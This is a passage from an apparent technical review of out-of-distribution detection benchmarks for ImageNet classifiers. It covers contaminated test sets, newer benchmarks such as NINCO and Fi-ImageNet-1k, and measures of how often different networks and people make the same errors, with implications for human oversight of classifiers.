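Contamination adds noise and also penalises better networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat outside the known classes, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and was confident enough to pass the detection threshold, so the benchmark recorded a failure. A ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that the benchmark recorded a success. The same thing happened with an empty desert road, where the transformer correctly identified a pole at the roadside.

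Removing the contaminated images improved the scores. On Species, the transformer's FPR@95 (the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when 95% of ordinary images are) fell by 25.6 points with softmax confidence as the detector and by 33.2 points with a stronger detector. More than 85% of one strong detector's recorded false positives on Species contained a known object.

The correction for ImageNet-O is smaller but still important for recent results. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best FPR@95 of the large transformer EVA02-L-448 drops from 18.0% on the full benchmark to 12.3%, or about one unfamiliar image in eight, on the 309 clean images. A perfect detector should accept known objects wherever they appear. If it accepted 95% of the contaminated fifth and none of the rest, its FPR@95 on the full benchmark would be about 19%, slightly worse than EVA02's. The uncleaned ImageNet-O can therefore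 no longer rank the best systems.

### Which ImageNet-O findings survive

The audit matters most for claims that networks give the *same* wrong label. If two networks both label a photograph of a table knife "plate", and the picture also contains a plate, a researcher who trusts the benchmark would count a same-label error even though both networks were right. Such cases probably also inflate the agreement rate, because two good networks are more likely to agree on an object that is there than on one that isn't. Anyone measuring same-label errors on ImageNet-O should first remove the contaminated fifth of the images.

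About four fifths of the images passed the check, however, so contamination can explain only part of the low detection scores. A rough calculation shows how much, assuming as before that confidence values follow bell curves, and that the clean images in ImageNet-O are no harder than unfiltered ones, for which confidence reaches an AUROC of about 80%. If the networks were as confident on the contaminated fifth as on ordinary photographs, the AUPR would be about 42%. If they were more confident on every contaminated picture than on any ordinary one, it would still be about 38%. The best of the 27 networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 24.8%, and many were near 16%. Most of the transfer must therefore come from pictures that really are unfamiliar.

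Contamination is a bigger problem for the separate benchmarks that Galil and colleagues built for each network. Their procedure sorts classes by the network's average confidence, so contaminated classes such as "orange tree" should collect at the hardest levels. Because 38.2% of the pool is contaminated, some of the near-chance detection at level 10 is probably an artefact. The viceroy butterfly isn't affected, because it is a different species from the monarch.

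ImageNet-A, the companion set of known objects, has a related problem with wrong labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimated how many using two large models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, whose errors they consider uncorrelated. When the two models agreed on an ordinary ImageNet-1K picture, they contradicted the corrected label 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A, they agreed on 3,541 pictures and contradicted the official label on 14.80% of them. If the excess comes from bad labels, about 433 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A are mislabelled ((14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541).

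Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, assuming that the models behave the same way on both sets. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because networks get them wrong. The method treats agreement between the two models as evidence that they are right, so if they share some of those mistakes, some of the 433 are correct labels that both models got wrong.

### NINCO

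To replace the contaminated sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of them species from the Species collection. The rest include foods, scenes and household objects. The researchers inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Their software displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image to help them remember ImageNet's thousand classes. They removed an image if an object from any of those classes was even partly visible or if they couldn't decide.

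They also read the class definitions strictly. The ImageNet-1K class "orangutan" lists the scientific name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan is arguably outside the class. But "orangutan" is also one of the class's names, and a network that gives that answer isn't making an error, so Sumatran orangutans couldn't go into NINCO.

The best combination they tested accepted an average of 27.5% of the images in each class. It paired a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the Mahalanobis detector, which uses the network's internal features instead of its final probabilities. Let h be the list of feature values for a picture, μ the average list for a class, and Σ a matrix that records how the features normally vary together. The detector computes

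(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

for every class and takes the smallest result. A large value means that the picture is far from every known class. The same transformer with plain confidence accepted 51.9%.

This approach doesn't work for every network. A ResNet-50 accepted 72.4% using confidence scores, 85.9% using the Mahalanobis detector, and 62.1% using the best of the eleven methods. No network trained only on ImageNet-1K got below 53.7% with any method.

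Pretraining on ImageNet-21K clearly helped, which raises the earlier objection that such networks have already seen the "unfamiliar" things. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by separating the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K from those that don't, and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped on the two groups. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from better features in general. More pretraining data isn't enough by itself, because several networks pretrained on captioned pictures were more accurate than the best transformer but worse at detection.

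Some classes are much harder than average. The best combination accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often classify as sea lions, and 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which they classify as barn spiders. Many people would make those mistakes too. But the combination also accepted 84% of the donuts, mostly as bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas as burritos.

Two networks with different designs had trouble with many of the same classes. With confidence as the detector, the transformer accepted 81% of the donut pictures and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, accepted 76%, so at least 57% passed both. They accepted 100% and 98.9% of the fur seal pictures, respectively. Passing the threshold doesn't require high confidence, so these figures don't show that both networks were sure.

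A transformer trained to choose among the ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal", identified 92% of the fur seals correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions. The differences between the two animals are therefore visible in the photographs, and poor vision alone doesn't explain the errors. Training a network only to tell sea lions from 999 other classes does little to teach it those differences.

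NINCO comes with 17 sets of synthetic images that any usable detector ought to reject, such as completely black, white or grey pictures, which a broken or covered camera might produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector and two similar ones each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt without pretraining, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while a detector using only the classifier's confidence rejected them all. A detector that does well on photographs of unfamiliar animals may therefore still accept blank images from a covered camera.

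### ImageNet-OOD and what detectors respond to

NINCO mixes pictures from many sources, so a detector might partly recognise the source instead of the new object. Yang and colleagues avoided this by building ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K. Their dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes. They spent 20 hours choosing the classes by hand and 6 hours removing mislabelled pictures. Some pairs of classes were far apart in WordNet but impossible to separate by eye. "Aqualung", for example, is a piece of breathing equipment, but nearly all of its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a known class.

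They then asked whether detectors respond to new objects or to new styles. ImageNet-OOD contains new objects, while ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions of known classes. They grouped the images in both sets by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, measured with the features of a separately trained network. At the same distance, three newer detectors flagged the renditions more readily than the new objects. The difference was smaller for plain confidence.

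In another experiment, the researchers ran the detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so no image is familiar or unfamiliar to them, and a sound detector should do no better or worse than chance. The detectors performed at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they confidently flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and rated noisy ones as familiar. They therefore partly measure a property of the pixels that is unrelated to what the network has learned.

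When the ordinary images were renditions from ImageNet-R instead of photographs, every detector's AUROC for picking out new objects fell below 50%. The confidence detector scored 48.0%, and the others scored between 35.0% and 46.2%. In that setting, a system that sends flagged images to a person would refer paintings of known objects ahead of photographs of unknown ones.

Some of the progress on older benchmarks also disappeared. A detector called ASH-B beat confidence by 5.5 AUROC points on OpenImage-O but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. For an overseer, separating correct answers from all wrong ones, including ordinary mistakes on known classes, is arguably more important than detecting new classes. Confidence did this best, at 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the raw top score. The raw score was slightly better at detecting new classes only because it rated ordinary photographs that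 the network had mislabelled more highly, and an overseer would want those flagged.

The two groups tested different networks, so these results don't necessarily contradict the large gains on NINCO. Yang and colleagues used 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the biggest improvements on networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and on their ResNet-50 the Mahalanobis detector also did worse than confidence.

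In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) warn that ImageNet-21K pretraining may inflate scores on ImageNet-OOD too. They instead made their own pictures by dropping 444 kinds of small objects, mostly food, past the camera of an industrial sorting machine. They handled one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so they knew what each picture showed.

Detection was still hard with clean data. The best of 22 detectors had an average FPR@95 of 35.7% on other foods, compared with 68.8% for plain confidence. In a network trained on almond products, the best detector accepted 90.6% of the wood pellets and 57.6% of the cigarette butts. Krumpl and colleagues add that a factory can't afford to throw away 5% of its good product, as it would at the FPR@95 threshold. With a threshold that keeps 99%, the best detector's false positive rate on other foods rose to 54.6%.

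### Unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet

The hardest test set so far, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, came out of an attempt to correct ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained no known object. Researchers from the same group in Prague then used images of this kind to build the new test set, published in September 2026.

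They began with 2,597 images to which the annotators had assigned no class. The annotators had marked 474 of them as showing nothing from ImageNet-1K and the other 2,123 as uncertain. For each picture, the researchers gathered five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, which could choose a known class or name something else
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
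- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the picture
- the known classes that the earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators independently labelled each picture as unfamiliar, containing a known object, or too ambiguous to decide. To label it unfamiliar, they had to name what it showed. If they agreed, the label stood. If not, a third annotator joined them, and the picture counted as ambiguous unless all three reached the same label.

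Only 655 images, covering 522 different things, were judged unfamiliar. Another 962 contained a known object, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 pictures that trained annotators had already declared to be outside ImageNet-1K, 197 contained a known object. Such a high error rate in hand checks suggests that the figures from any single audit, including the 20.2% for ImageNet-O, depend on who looked and how long they spent.

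In just over half of the 655 images, the object is closely related to the class on the original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Other labels are much less accurate, such as "wool" for a picture of a cloudy sky.

The eight supervised networks in the test ranged from a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters to DINOv3-7B with 6.7 billion. For four of these networks, this table gives the lowest FPR@95 that any of the 21 detectors achieved.

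| Network | ImageNet-O | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2% | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16-384 | 31.9% | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L-448 | 18.0% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

The newer networks' error rates on the three older sets are between a quarter and three fifths of the ResNet-50's. On the new set, the best of them still accepts almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The researchers extended the test to 30 classifiers, and none of the added ones did better. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped in all seven pairs of otherwise matching networks, but only by an average of 4.7 points.

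The small size of the set doesn't explain the gap. With 655 images, the margin of error is at most 3.9 points either way. When the researchers drew random groups of 655 from the other test sets, the average results were within 0.13 points of those for the full sets.

The ResNet-50 results also qualify what Hendrycks and colleagues found about detectors. This version was trained only on ImageNet-1K, but with the best of the 21 methods it reached an AUROC of 79.5% on ImageNet-O, far above chance. A newer training recipe and detectors that use internal features probably both helped. Even so, 69.2% of the images passed the detector at the usual threshold.

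### Supplying names for unfamiliar things

Vision-language models such as CLIP compare a picture with whatever class names a user supplies, so they have no fixed list of classes. When the researchers supplied only the 1,000 known names, eight such models did about as badly as the supervised networks or worse. Each model's best FPR@95 was between 71.8% and 87.0%.

They then added *negative labels*, names of things outside the known classes. For each name, the method divides its similarity to the picture by 0.01 and takes the exponential. If K is the sum of these values over the known names and N is the sum over the negative ones, the picture's score is

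K / (K + N).

A low score marks the picture as unfamiliar. Because the similarities are divided by 0.01, a name whose similarity is 0.05 higher counts about 148 times as much, so one well-chosen negative name can decide the result.

The choice of names mattered a great deal. With 5,000 WordNet words chosen to be far from the known classes, the average FPR@95 over the eight models was 74.6%. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused neighbours of each known class, the average fell to 58.6%. The best result from any usable combination was 51.2%, from SigLIP2-g with both lists.

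As a check, the researchers gave the models the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar things. The average fell to 13.8%, and SigLIP2-g reached 6.0%. Nobody could do this in practice, since it requires knowing the answers in advance. But the result shows that the models' features already contain most of the information needed to tell these pictures apart, as the fur seal results showed for the supervised transformer. It also confirms on a large scale the problem with an "anything else" class.

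### People as the filter

The Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures weren't selected based on a network's confidence, so the main objection to ImageNet-O, that it only measures what is hard for a ResNet-50, doesn't apply to them. The set also gives a rough idea of how common unfamiliar pictures are, which ImageNet-O can't. Verified unfamiliar pictures make up 655 of 50,000, or 1.3% of a collection that people had already checked. If all the ambiguous ones were unfamiliar too, the share would be 3.3%.

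Another selection effect remains, because human labellers had accepted each of these pictures as an example of a known class before it entered ImageNet. The set therefore favours things that look like a known class to a person, and the 64.4% doesn't apply to unfamiliar pictures in general. The same process produced the training images, which probably contain similar mistakes. If some of the "lynx" training photographs show black-footed cats, a network that confidently labels such a cat "lynx" has learned its training labels correctly. Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set, so the size of the effect of training mistakes is unknown.

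The results do imply that the networks accepted many of the same pictures. With plain confidence as the detector, the eight supervised networks accepted between 70.5% and 85.8% of the pictures, so any two of them must both have accepted at least 48%. But independent errors at those rates would overlap by at least 54%, so the 48% minimum is no evidence that the networks fail together more often than chance predicts. It also doesn't show that they chose the same labels.

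The history of these pictures is a problem for the referral rule, which assumes that a person who sees the doubtful case will catch the error. One of the 655 pictures shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but its official label was "electric ray". A reviewer with no more expertise than ImageNet's original labellers might well have approved that answer.

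## Comparing models' errors image by image

All 525 networks that Galil and colleagues tested labelled most viceroy butterflies "monarch", but that is one unusually hard class. Measuring how often networks fail together in general requires comparing their answers image by image. Most researchers who have done this recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so there is good evidence about how often networks fail on the same images, but much less about how often they give the same wrong label or are confident in their shared errors.

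### Error consistency

Two networks that are both 95% accurate will agree on most images however different they are, because both are usually right. A useful measure has to subtract this expected agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) does this with Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check whether two people answering the same questionnaire agree more than chance would predict. The paper calls the result *error consistency*.

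Two classifiers match on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share of matches is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With c_obs for the share of matches actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A kappa of 0 means the classifiers match no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. A negative value means they tend to fail on different images.

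Suppose two classifiers are each 80% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they instead match in this way on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Out of 100 images, both are then wrong on 15, compared with 4 if their errors were independent. The second classifier gets only 5 of the first one's 20 mistakes right, compared with 16 if their errors were independent.

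Kappa can be low just because the classifiers differ in accuracy. If one is 90% accurate and the other 60%, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70% of images, even when the better one fails only where the worse one does. They would agree this way on 58% of images by chance, so kappa can't exceed 0.29. Small test sets also make kappa noisy. With 160 images, two classifiers with independent errors will often have a kappa as far from zero as 0.15 or -0.15.

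On ImageNet-O, kappa doesn't exist. Every answer is wrong, so both accuracies are 0, the expected and observed shares of matches are both 100%, and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Agreement there has to be measured on the labels themselves. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use a suitable measure called *misclassification agreement*. It takes only the images that both classifiers get wrong and applies the kappa formula to the labels:

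MA = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of these images on which both classifiers give the same wrong label, and p_e is the share expected by chance. p_e is the sum, over all labels, of how often the first classifier uses the label times how often the second does.

Suppose two networks give the same label to 40% of the ImageNet-O images. If each spreads its answers evenly over the thousand classes, chance agreement is 0.1% and the measure is almost exactly 0.40. If each labels a fifth of the images "jellyfish" and spreads its other answers thinly, chance agreement is about 4% and the measure drops to 0.375. The plain percentage of matching labels is therefore already a good guide with a thousand classes, but less so with ten.

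Kappa could still measure shared confidence on ImageNet-O if "above the threshold" and "below the threshold" replaced "right" and "wrong". It would then show whether two networks are both above the threshold on the same unfamiliar pictures more often than expected by chance, given their FPR@95 figures. The studies of error consistency discussed below didn't use kappa this way.

### Sixteen networks and a few people

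Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with each other and with people. They used four kinds of image:

- *Cue conflict*: 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clocks.
- *Line drawings*: 160 pictures reduced to their edges by software.
- *Silhouettes*: 160 objects filled in with black.
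- *Ordinary photographs* from ImageNet, as a baseline.

Ten people took part in each of the first three experiments, and two in the last. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. To make the networks' answers comparable, the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each category. Confusing two breeds of dog therefore didn't count as an error, so the errors that did count were fairly large.

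In all three experiments with altered images, pairs of networks were more consistent than pairs of people. The highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the line drawings. These two networks come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. Networks from the same family were only slightly more consistent on average. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that combining several such networks may help less than hoped, since a combination works best when its members make different mistakes.

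Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the cue-conflict images and the line drawings. On the cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, while ResNet-50 and a person had 0.068. The older AlexNet had a slightly higher kappa with people, at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system and built with feedback connections, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

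The low figures are mildly encouraging for oversight. If kappa is near zero, a person is about as likely to be right on the images a network gets wrong as on the others, so the person's judgement adds something, and much more than another network of the same kind would.

However, all of these images show known classes in a new style, so the experiments don't show whether two networks would both confidently classify a photosphere as a jellyfish. They also don't show why the networks are so alike, since all sixteen had the same training data.

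### Images that are right for every network or wrong for every network

High consistency could mean that networks work in similar ways, or that some images are easy for every network and others are too hard for any. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations using the ImageNet validation set.

They first trained variants of ResNet-18, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the initial weights, the learning rate, the order of the data, the sample of training images or the architecture. Kappa was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture made barely more difference than tiny random effects in the hardware.

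Thirteen of these networks, with an average accuracy of 69%, all classified the same 48.2% of the images correctly and all misclassified the same 14.3%. If every image were equally hard and the errors were independent, all thirteen would be right on only about 0.8% of the images and all wrong on practically none. Nearly half of a typical network's errors were on images that the other twelve also got wrong.

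The researchers then repeated the count with eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP, a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a heavily compressed model and one trained on photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. Even so, all eleven were right on 46.0% of the images, termed "trivial", and all were wrong on 11.5%, termed "impossible". (One passage of the paper gives the criterion as all models but one.) Swapping one of these models for another would therefore make no difference to the score on nearly 60% of the validation set.

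A mix of very easy and very hard images is enough to produce a high kappa. Suppose two networks are always right on 50% of the images and always wrong on 15%, and on the remaining 35% each is right half the time, independently of the other. Each is then 67.5% accurate. They are both right or both wrong on 82.5% of the images, against 56% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.60, even though their errors are independent on every image where one could be right and the other wrong.

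Real networks are somewhat like this. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa fell sharply and approached zero for many pairs of models. They conclude that the make-up of the dataset hides real differences between models.

That test somewhat exaggerates the differences, because the researchers removed images based on whether the models agreed. With only two models, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements, and kappa would be as low as possible. With eleven or thirteen models the effect is weaker, but it still lowers kappa. The researchers correctly reply that any two models could still have agreed on the remaining images, but the selection makes agreement less likely.

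The distinction matters more to someone designing a network than to someone supervising one. A supervisor can't remove the impossible images, because nobody has marked them. Whatever the reason for the shared failures, a second model from this group of eleven would also have been wrong on those 11.5%. A different wrong answer from the second model might still have alerted the supervisor, but the paper reports only whether answers were right or wrong, not how often the wrong answers differed.

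### How faulty labels inflate agreement

Some of the impossible images are probably impossible only because their labels are wrong. If ImageNet's label for a photograph of a tabby cat is "lynx", every network that correctly answers "tabby" is marked wrong, and the better the networks are, the more consistently they are marked wrong together.

Wrong labels can raise kappa a good deal. Suppose two networks each give the true answer 80% of the time, with independent errors, so their real kappa is 0. Suppose also that 12% of the official labels are wrong, roughly the share Volkov and colleagues found in the validation set, and that both networks are always marked wrong on those images. Their measured accuracy falls to 70.4%. They are both marked right or both marked wrong on 71.8% of the images, compared with 58.3% expected by chance, so their measured kappa is 0.32.

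The assumption is a little too strong, since a network trained on similar mistakes will sometimes reproduce the faulty label and be marked correct. Bad labels alone also can't explain a kappa of 0.7. Meding and colleagues found that the label errors identified by an automated tool amplified the pattern but didn't cause it, and removing them made only a minor difference to the number of impossible images. But they cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation labels are wrong, half the rate Volkov and colleagues later found by hand, so the real effect of label errors may be larger than they measured.

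Pictures of several objects cause a milder version of the problem, because the official label names only one of them. Meding and colleagues asked eight people about a sample of images that excluded known label errors. The models' average accuracy was 64% on images where people saw a clear main object and 37% where they saw none. Unusual presentation mattered about as much, with average accuracy at 61% for objects shown in a normal way and 34% for those shown in a very odd way. So some of the shared errors are real failures of recognition, and others are reasonable labels for pictures with no clear main object.

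### The same wrong answer

The best direct evidence on same-label errors comes from artificial pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images that look like nothing in particular but get a confident label from a network. Their program started with simple random patterns, altered them at random, and kept any new pattern that scored higher for some class than all earlier ones. After 5,000 rounds, the network's median confidence across the thousand ImageNet classes was 88%. The pictures often contain a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but people wouldn't guess the label from them.

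The researchers then showed the pictures to a second network that had not been used to evolve them. In the table, "same design" means the two networks differed only in their random starting weights. The digit networks label each picture as one of the ten handwritten digits.

| Pair of networks | Same label | Same label, both at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same design | 64.4% | 6.1% |
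| ImageNet, bred on GoogLeNet and shown to AlexNet | 20.7% | not reported |
| ImageNet, bred on AlexNet and shown to GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not reported |
| Digits, same design | 46.0% | 27.3% |

Since the pictures are spread over all the classes, chance agreement is about 0.1% for ImageNet and 10% for the digits. All the figures for matching labels are far above that. Corrected for chance, misclassification agreement is about 0.64 for the ImageNet pair in the first row and about 0.40 for the digit pair in the last row.

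The drop from 64.4% to 6.1% is the most relevant result for oversight, because the wrong label carried over to the second network much more often than the extreme confidence did. A system that compared only the two networks' labels would accept nearly two thirds of these pictures. A system that also required both networks to be at least 99% confident would accept about one in sixteen. When the networks agreed on a label, the one used to produce the picture was more confident in 96.6% of cases. Part of that difference in confidence is expected, because the program searched for patterns that suited that network. An unknown share of the pictures also never reached 99% on the first network.

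Nguyen and colleagues also evolved pictures against three networks of different designs at once, scoring each picture by their average confidence. For 231 of the 1,000 classes, they found pictures with an average of at least 90%, which is possible only if each network gives the label at least 70%. These pictures show that a search can find errors shared by all three networks, but not that such errors are common, because the search selected for high average confidence across the three.

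Adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels an attacker has altered, provide a second line of evidence because some of them also fool other networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) tested this with two digit classifiers, one ordinary and one trained on such attacks. Images altered to fool the ordinary classifier caused errors in the other 19.6% of the time, and images altered to fool the attack-trained classifier caused errors in the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Such rates count any error, so they measure shared failure but not whether the classifiers give the same wrong label.

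In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) compared the wrong labels that two networks gave the same altered images. They took pictures that both networks classified correctly, altered them until the first network was wrong, and sorted the second network's answers into correct answers, "same mistakes" that matched the first network's wrong label, and "different mistakes". Most of the second network's errors were same mistakes. Across pairs of networks, the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall error rate. Networks that are easily fooled by images altered to fool each other therefore mostly give the same wrong answer.

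However, the two networks always made some different mistakes. In one experiment, about 20% of the altered pictures led the second network to a different wrong label, even when both networks had the same design and starting weights. Stronger alterations increased the number of shared mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

All of these tests used datasets with ten classes. If the second network picked one of the nine wrong labels at random, it would match the first about 11% of the time, so matching in most cases is still far above chance. But ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, which gives two networks more ways to differ. Where two ten-class networks both label a picture "dog", one ImageNet network might label it "beagle" and another "basset". The figures that Waseda and colleagues report are therefore probably higher than they would be for ImageNet.

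No published study appears to measure how often two networks give the same wrong label to an ImageNet-O picture, though three come close. Nguyen and colleagues compared labels on pictures of no known class, but the pictures were synthetic. Waseda and colleagues compared labels on altered photographs of known things. Galil and colleagues reported labels for real photographs of an unfamiliar thing, but only for the viceroy butterfly.

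The missing measurement would be easy to make by running pairs of networks on the benchmark and counting the pictures on which their labels match, and how many of those both networks label with high confidence. The 309 clean pictures from Bitterwolf and colleagues would be enough, since the margin of error would be at most about 6 percentage points either way, small enough to tell a rate of 20% from one of 60%.

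### Generative classifiers and newer tests

The sixteen networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared are now old. Researchers have since studied whether newer models fail more like people, which also gives some idea of whether they fail less like the old networks.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested models that create pictures from text as classifiers. For two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a photograph and had the model restore it once for each class, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The predicted class was the one whose restored version was closest to the original. Ordinary classifiers, which compute class scores directly, are called *discriminative*.

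Across 17 sets of altered images, Imagen's average error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model tested, while a ResNet-50 scored 0.21. On the cue-conflict images, the discriminative models made errors similar to one another's, while the generative models' errors were more like people's.

A bias toward texture probably explains much of that split. Of the cue-conflict images that a ResNet-50 labeled by either shape or texture, it labeled only 21% by shape. The figure was 99% for Imagen and 96% for people. If the shape counts as the right answer, two networks that both rely on texture will be wrong on many of the same images. They will probably also give the same wrong label, because each image has only one borrowed texture, although the study reports only whether answers were right.

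A generative design doesn't guarantee different errors. Parti, the third generative model, had an error consistency of 0.23 with people, barely above the ResNet-50's. CLIP, which isn't generative, reached 0.28 with a larger set of prompts. The models also differ in training data, so the study can't show how much the generative method contributes. Generative classifiers still have to pick a class from a list, like any other classifier, and Jaini and colleagues didn't test these models on unfamiliar objects.

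Older kinds of altered images, such as those with blur or noise, have also become easier for models trained on pictures scraped from the web, where such defects are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur naturally. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people.

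The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead. Yet error consistency (kappa) between models and people still ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. The researchers conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That may well be right, but a model that is much more accurate than a person can't have a high kappa with them, as in the 90% and 60% example above. Some of the low values may therefore reflect the gap in accuracy rather than different ways of seeing.

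Another weakness of such comparisons is that a given amount of blur and a given amount of noise aren't equally hard. To address this, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy. They called conditions that made images moderately harder for people "near" and those that made them much harder "far". (These terms are unrelated to the near and far OOD sets described earlier, which contain new classes.) They left out conditions so extreme that people could only guess, since agreement there means little.

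Among the 31 models, those trained on pictures with captions were the most human-like overall. In near conditions, convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did. In far conditions, vision transformers were the more human-like of the two, and the convolutional networks' errors had almost nothing in common with people's. An error-consistency score averaged over all levels of distortion would have hidden this reversal. In both conditions, no model agreed with people nearly as much as two people agreed with each other.

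The study also shows that people can fail on the same images without choosing the same wrong labels. When the researchers greatly reduced the contrast of images, people agreed strongly on which ones they could still recognise, but hardly at all on what the others showed. People's error consistency was similar under visual noise and under blur, but they chose the same wrong answers much more often under noise. Xu and colleagues think that some distortions create a "false lead", a specific wrong answer that many observers choose, while others only remove information.

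ImageNet-O pictures seem more likely to mislead models toward a particular class. Each one made the ResNet-50 used for the filter confident of a specific class, so something in the picture suggested that class, at least for that network. If other networks respond to the same thing, they should often give the same wrong label to an ImageNet-O picture. The study can't confirm this prediction, because it compared models with people and not with each other, and used only distorted pictures of known things.

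### Similar features on ImageNet-O

Networks can also be compared by their internal features, the long list of numbers that a network computes for each picture before its class scores. Each network arranges these numbers in its own way, so they can't be compared directly across networks. Instead, researchers can check whether pictures with similar numbers in one network also have similar numbers in the other. According to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, networks become more alike in this sense as they grow, even if they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data.

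Much of the early evidence that image models resemble one another came from networks trained on ImageNet and compared on similar photographs, so the resemblance might have been limited to familiar kinds of images. A small, informal replication found that the strong correlations between models' alignment scores persisted on ImageNet-O but were much weaker on randomly generated images. It gives few details of how the correlations were calculated, so its results are only tentative evidence.

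*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper by Gröger, Wen and Brbić at EPFL, raises a more general objection. It argues that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks produce longer lists of numbers, which can look alike by chance when too few pictures are used. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match tends to be higher.

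To correct for this, the researchers shuffle the pictures so that each picture's features in the first network are paired with a random picture's features in the second. Any similarity that remains is accidental. They repeat this many times and rescale the real score so that zero means no more similarity than the shuffled pairs would give. After this correction, the trend for larger models to be more similar overall mostly disappeared. Agreement about each picture's close neighbours, the pictures most like it, remained.

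The random images in the ImageNet-O replication partly answer the objection. The networks had the same width and depth when they processed random images, so if size alone had produced the correlations, the correlations should have been about as strong on those images. This argument assumes that both tests used a similar number of images, and it doesn't replace the shuffling procedure, which nobody seems to have applied to ImageNet-O.

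Agreement about close neighbours is also the kind of similarity most relevant to labels, because a network tends to give neighbouring pictures the same label. But two networks could both place all the photospheres in ImageNet-O close together and still label them differently, one as "jellyfish" and the other as "lampshade". Predicting a same-label error from features would require checking whether both networks place the photospheres nearest to the same known class.

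## Theory and training experiments on why errors are confident and shared

Image-by-image comparisons show how often networks share errors, but they don't explain why the errors are shared or why networks are so confident in them. Two lines of research on confidence seem to disagree. A proof about one common kind of network implies near-certainty far from the training data, while later experiments found that networks become less confident as images become less familiar. Most of the evidence on shared errors suggests that they come from the training images.

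### Near-certainty far from the training data

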